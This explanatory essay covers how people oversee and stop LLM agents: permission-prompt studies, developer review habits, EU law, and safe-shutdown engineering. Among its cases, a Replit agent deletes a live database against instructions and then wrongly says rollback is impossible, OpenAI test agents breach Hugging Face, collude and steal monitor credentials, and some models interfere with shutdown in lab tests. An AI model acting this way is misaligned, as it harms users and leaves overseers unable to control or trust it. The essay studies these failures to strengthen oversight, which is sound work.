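Permission prompts often give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. Of the 290 reports it covers, user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

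People did much better when they could see the consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request.

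The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to the wording alone. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to write software. Also, actions that go beyond a request are not always dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have considered helpful. The group blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

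Yan also tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. In one, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. But people blocked only 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than people who were asked about every action.

In the other, people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 prompts per person, and blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Fewer prompts therefore did not make people stricter, though the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

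### When a question is no longer worth asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's basic rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. To relax this, let h be the chance that a person catches an error when asked. Asking costs the person's time, and errors still get through whenever the person misses them:

cost of asking + chance of error × (1 − h) × cost of error

Asking pays only if this is less than the average cost of acting, which is the chance of error times its cost. The condition simplifies to:

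chance of error × cost of error × h > cost of asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do not make this calculation. It combines their rule with catch rates from other studies, and assumes that h is the same for all errors and that people never refuse a correct action. These are the levels of confidence below which an agent should ask:

| Chance that the person catches an error (h) | Error costs 4 questions | Error costs 100 questions |
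|---|---|---|
| 100%, the original rule | 75% | 99% |
| 59.6%, Yan's participants approving every action | 58% | 98% |
| 17%, Anthropic's testers early in a session | Never | 94% |
| 13.6%, all of Anthropic's testers | Never | 93% |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | Never | 80% |

At h = 0.136, asking can be worthwhile only if an error is more than about seven times as bad as having to ask a question. If an error is only four times as bad, asking provides just 4 × 0.136 = 0.54 questions' worth of protection, even when the agent is certain to be wrong.

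The rule compares asking with acting, and both can be bad. Suppose an agent is 95% confident and an error is as bad as 100 questions. Measured in questions, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from acting and 1 + 0.05 × 0.864 × 100 = 5.3 from asking, where 0.864 is the share of errors that asking fails to prevent. Asking is slightly worse, but acting still has a 5% chance of error, so the developer should look for another safeguard, such as a backup or a sandbox.

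The values of h come from requests to approve an action, so they do not apply to open questions, such as which of two databases the user meant. People may answer open questions well because they have to supply the information themselves. The calculation also treats each question separately. If approval fatigue is real, every unnecessary prompt lowers h for the next one, in addition to taking a few seconds to answer.

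### How developers check an agent's work

Developers have other ways to oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most with at least seven years of programming experience. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's work.

The developers set limits and instructions in advance, planned the task with the agent, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing, which was difficult because they had not written the code and had to check it again after every correction. They relied on four shortcuts:

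- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit".

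Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything a fast agent does. But the first three often depend on evidence that the agent itself produced. If the agent misunderstands the task, its plan, code and tests can all contain the same mistake. Tests that a person wrote or carefully checked are a better safeguard.

The interviews show what developers do but not how often it fails. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and cost hardly limited their use of agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied considerably.

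Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make people careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, but the difference is too small to be reliable. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code, so a careful code review can miss it.

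Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The survey relies on developers' accounts of their own habits and cannot show what causes them.

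### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow long, fast sequences of actions while doing their own work, and soon stops paying attention. Over months, they lose the skill to judge the work because the agent does it for them. The better the agent gets, the less prepared they are for its rare failures, as Bainbridge argued earlier about industrial plants.

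LLM-based agents add a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers train models partly on people's approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are easy to check, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has measured.

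Others, including Anthropic in its study of agent autonomy, are more optimistic about people who stop approving each step and intervene selectively, and see fewer prompts as a sensible use of attention. Both sides expect approving every action to work badly, but they disagree about whether people who stop doing it can still notice a serious problem.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people tire within a session, though it compares different testers. The experiment does not test whether people lose skill over months, and much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for that comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new users, which a simple loss of alertness would not explain, but the count does not show whether they interrupted at the right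 moments.

Selective intervention may not save people's attention for important decisions, because those who give an agent more freedom also seem to review its remaining requests less closely. Wu and colleagues found that in 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

In the same survey, 65% of developers gave a misunderstood task or wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, but only 34% gave a risky or destructive command. A user may have several minutes to notice that an agent is heading in the wrong direction, while a command that deletes files takes effect in moments. Selective intervention can therefore work for slow mistakes, but it leaves the user too little time to catch fast ones unless something stops the agent first.

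The two views are closer on remedies than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, for example by letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it. They recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks too, which could reduce fatigue. But if Anthropic's figures are a guide, a rested reviewer would still miss about five in six dangerous commands, so clearer prompts and automatic limits probably matter more than rest.

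*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people know which ones to check more carefully. It also warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. A company that loosens an agent's permissions because its staff always say yes could therefore be mistaking fatigue for trust.

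Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether people catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this once for each tester. An employer could do the same to measure h for its own staff instead of assuming that their approval is an effective check. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and managers could use the results to judge employees. Staff might also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

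### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system has to enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
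- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a safe state.

*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes, but the overlap between Anthropic's testers and its classifier shows that this cannot be assumed.

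Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's duties depend on what it does and whom it affects, not on how it is built. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the paper does not class ordinary coding agents that way. Most of the permission prompts in these studies would therefore fall outside Article 14. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

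Where the article does apply, it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A company could give trained staff clear information and an approval button, and they might still approve most dangerous actions. Knowing about automation bias may not help them much, since the developers in Wu's survey who knew about problems with agents were no more careful. But the article does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch.

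## Can a software agent be stopped safely?

Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. Engineers can define that state for a train or a robot arm. But a software agent changes things outside itself, such as databases, bank accounts and other people's inboxes, and switching it off does not undo those changes.

### Halfway through the job

Suppose a company has an agent move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record, the agent makes a copy, checks it and deletes the original. Someone notices a mistake and shuts down the agent's process after 4,000 records. The new database holds 4,000 records, the old one holds about 6,000, and one record may be in both. If the agent had instead deleted each original before writing the copy, one record might be in neither, because it existed only in the memory of the process that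 was shut down.

Even if every record survives, a billing program that reads only the old database will miss 4,000 customers the next time it runs. Staff could finish or reverse the move, but either way they need to know exactly where the agent stopped.

Payments are harder to put right. Suppose an agent has to send 200 refunds, and staff stop it after 120. The bank has completed 90 and is still processing 29, and the agent never received a reply about the last one. Stopping the agent doesn't recall any of the 120. An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar example and points out that the business would still have to check whether a payment was pending, had completed or could still be stopped.

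If staff run the whole job again, up to 120 customers could get a second refund, costing up to £6,000. If they start with the 121st customer, the 120th may get nothing. Many payment services avoid this problem by accepting a unique reference with each instruction. If the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again, so staff can safely resend every instruction with its original reference.

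An agent's work is therefore in a safe state only if the agent can't start new actions, nothing it has already started will cause harm, and the data it was changing are complete and consistent. Shutting down the agent's process achieves only the first of these at best.

### Making changes reversible

A database transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. The agent's changes become permanent only when it commits them. If it stops before then, the database automatically restores the earlier data, so the design is fail-safe. An agent that moves records within one database in batches of 100 can lose at most one batch of work, and no record is left half-moved.

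Moving records between two databases is harder, since one could commit without the other. The usual solution, two-phase commit, adds a coordinating program that has the databases commit only after both have prepared the change and confirmed that they can complete it. But if the coordinator fails after they confirm and before it instructs them to commit, neither database can determine whether to commit, and both keep the affected records locked until the coordinator recovers. The data stay consistent, but customers may be unable to use their accounts in the meantime.

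Rolling back a database doesn't undo a payment or unsend an email. For such steps, developers can write compensating actions, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for a booking. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 and called a sequence of steps with compensating actions a saga. If a saga stops partway, a program runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order. This program must be separate from the agent and keep its own record of those steps, because staff may have switched the agent off. Compensation may also not fully work, for example when a company asks a customer to return a mistaken refund that the customer has already spent.

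It is often better to delay the permanent step. The agent could copy all 10,000 records and leave the originals alone while staff check the copies. The company then switches its other programs to the new database and deletes the old one a month later. Until the switch, the company can stop the agent at any moment and keep using the old database. But it has to pay for extra storage and carry over any changes that customers make during the copying.

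Payments can wait in a queue for an hour, and emails can wait as drafts. Only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents that Anthropic examined seemed irreversible, so a company may need to delay few actions. The delay protects the company only if staff can notice a mistake and empty the queue before the delay ends.

### Limiting the damage and cutting off access

Some harm will usually get through before anyone reacts. It is roughly:

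harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

An agent that wrongly sends ten £50 refunds a minute gives away £15,000 if staff take half an hour to stop it. A limit of five refunds a minute would halve the loss. A spending limit is stronger because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone reacts. A £2,000 limit would end the refunds after four minutes. The payment system has to enforce the limit itself and apply it to all the agents' refunds combined, since a hundred agents with £2,000 each could still give away £200,000.

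Agents use credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, to access other systems. If a credential lasts five minutes and a separate service has to renew it, staff can end the agent's access by stopping the renewals, even if they can't reach the agent. Access also ends if the renewal service breaks down. With a shorter lifetime, a stop takes effect sooner, but even a brief fault in the service can interrupt normal work.

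A watchdog is a timer that cuts off access when a regular signal stops. For example, a supervising program might send the signal every 10 seconds after checking the agent's latest actions, with the watchdog closing the agent's network connection after 30 seconds without a signal. This works like the dead man's device on trains, and it has the same weakness if the signal continues when nothing is being checked. Cutting access at a bad moment can also leave a transfer half-finished, much as Fukushima's valves closed when the reactor needed them open. Watchdogs and expiring credentials therefore work best with changes that the company can reverse.

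Staff can reduce this problem by stopping an agent in two steps, as engineers do with a heavy robot arm. The software around the model first lets the agent finish the current record and gives it no more work. If the agent is still active after, say, 20 seconds, the system cuts off its access. In laboratory tests, many models have complied with shutdown, but some have interfered with it even when instructed to allow it. The second step should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation.

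In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to make sure they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. An agent has several plugs. The language model often runs on another company's servers, while the software that connects it to tools, known as a harness, runs elsewhere. Cutting off one part can leave others working:

| What staff cut off | What ends | What may continue |
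|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | That copy of the agent | Other agents it started, and jobs on other machines |
| Its credentials and network access | New actions on connected systems | Instructions those systems have already accepted |
| Its link to the model | New decisions by the model | Programs the agent has already started |

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting both network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. They should also give each agent its own identity and use short-lived credentials where possible. With separate identities, staff can cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

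### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Fast software caused large losses before companies had LLM-based agents. Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems flooded the market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why nobody stopped the system sooner. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

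Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders activated it. The old code no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders to fill 212 customer requests that the market had already filled.

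In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring tool raised no alarm and did not display the limit, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

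By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Together, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have stopped the orders within the first second. Knight already had the necessary technology, since one of its trading groups used it to shut down certain strategies automatically when they exceeded their limits.

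Staff looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran the old code too, which made the problem worse. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if someone has checked that that version works.

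Disconnecting the system stopped the orders, but Knight was still in danger because it held billions of dollars of positions it didn't want. These positions eventually cost it the $460 million. A faster stop would have left Knight with much smaller positions, but even a perfect off switch could not have reversed trades it had already made with other people.

### A deleted database

Stopping an agent doesn't help if the harmful action takes only a moment. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which by his account held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

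The agent then wrote that the database could not be rolled back. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked because the deletion had not affected an earlier copy.

Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete data. A read-only database credential would have enforced the ban. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test databases from live ones, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separate databases are the more dependable protection because they limit the damage even if the model fails to follow an instruction.

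Restoring a backup can also undo correct work. If the backup is six hours old, staff lose six hours of correct changes along with the agent's mistake, unless they can replay those changes from a log. A backup also cannot retrieve anything the agent has sent to someone else.

### Hundreds of agents at once

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products do such things, but it is more useful as a record of what it takes to stop many agents. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an outside investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant them to work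 separately, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give the following dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents, but on-call staff leave the evaluation running |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents are active in Hugging Face's systems |
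| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, and blocks new runs |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the whole family of research models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version of the model still in use and shuts it down |

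The system detected a problem in time, two weeks before the intrusion, but people misinterpreted the first alert, as at Three Mile Island. Hugging Face then had to contain the intrusion alone, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests.

Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stopped run. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A monitor is a weak safeguard if the agents it watches can obtain its credentials, because it may then fail when they do.

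Besides ending the runs, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 stores of files that the agents had used to exchange messages, and had to rebuild the affected computer cluster. An account remains after the agent that created it is gone, and another agent can use it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company also rebuilt the machines that the agents had reached, and cancelled and replaced the affected credentials.

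The model that turned up on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, suggests that a company can stop all its agents only if it has a complete list of what is running. OpenAI says it is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

OpenAI has also changed what staff should do when they are unsure. It aims to notify people within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the evaluation continue. Pausing by default is sensible when it does little harm. But half an hour is a long time for fast software. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time.

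The rule also relies on someone answering. OpenAI's report describes a system, still in development, that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert within a short time.

OpenAI judges in hindsight that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning and their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the shutdown therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

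### What official advice asks for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that agents fail safe by default, meaning that they stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. This is a sound default, but it works only if the agent or a monitor detects the uncertainty. The coding agents that Trinh and colleagues tested often missed gaps in their instructions.

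The agencies also want agents to keep working in part if some functions fail. The two recommendations can conflict. Stopping a malfunctioning agent protects the database it works on, but an agent that balances the load on a hospital's computers may do more harm by stopping, as driverless cars did when they blocked intersections. The guidance leaves each organisation to choose between stopping and continuing in part. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, and those that follow this advice will rarely have an agent that does more harm by stopping.

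In the joint guidance, "rollback" mainly means returning an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, which does not undo the changes the agent has already made to customer records. The guidance also recommends ways to reverse an agent's actions after a task, and human approval before actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. It recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and incident plans that organisations test regularly.

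In its own guidance, the NCSC also asks organisations to plan for failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg quotes the guidance's conclusion that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC plans to replace its interim August 2026 advice on emergency shutdown with formal guidance.

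California is at an earlier stage. Gulf News reports that an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order does not show that such a shutoff exists. Stopping a company's own service would not stop any copies of the model that other organisations run independently.

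These documents recommend measures but do not test them. Companies have used several of the measures, including transactions, backups and expiring credentials, in ordinary software for decades. That experience is good evidence that a database will undo an unfinished transaction, whatever program began it. It is weaker evidence for credentials and network limits, because an agent that loses access may look for another way in, which most ordinary programs don't do. The joint guidance warns that methods for evaluating the security of agents are still immature.

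Homeland Security Newswire proposes "stand-down drills" to fill this gap. An organisation would order an agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The agent would get no access to real systems until it had passed. Drills would also have to cover teams of agents, since testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. The proposal has no published results yet, but drills are cheap and have good precedents. A drill at Buncefield would have revealed that nobody had connected the emergency stop button.

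A useful drill for the company with 10,000 customer records would run the agent on copies of the data and interrupt it at several random points, including between a deletion and the next write. Staff would measure the time until the last change took effect, count missing or duplicated records, and then try to restart the job. If they checked only that the agent's process had ended, they could count the drill as a success even though a customer's record was missing from both databases.
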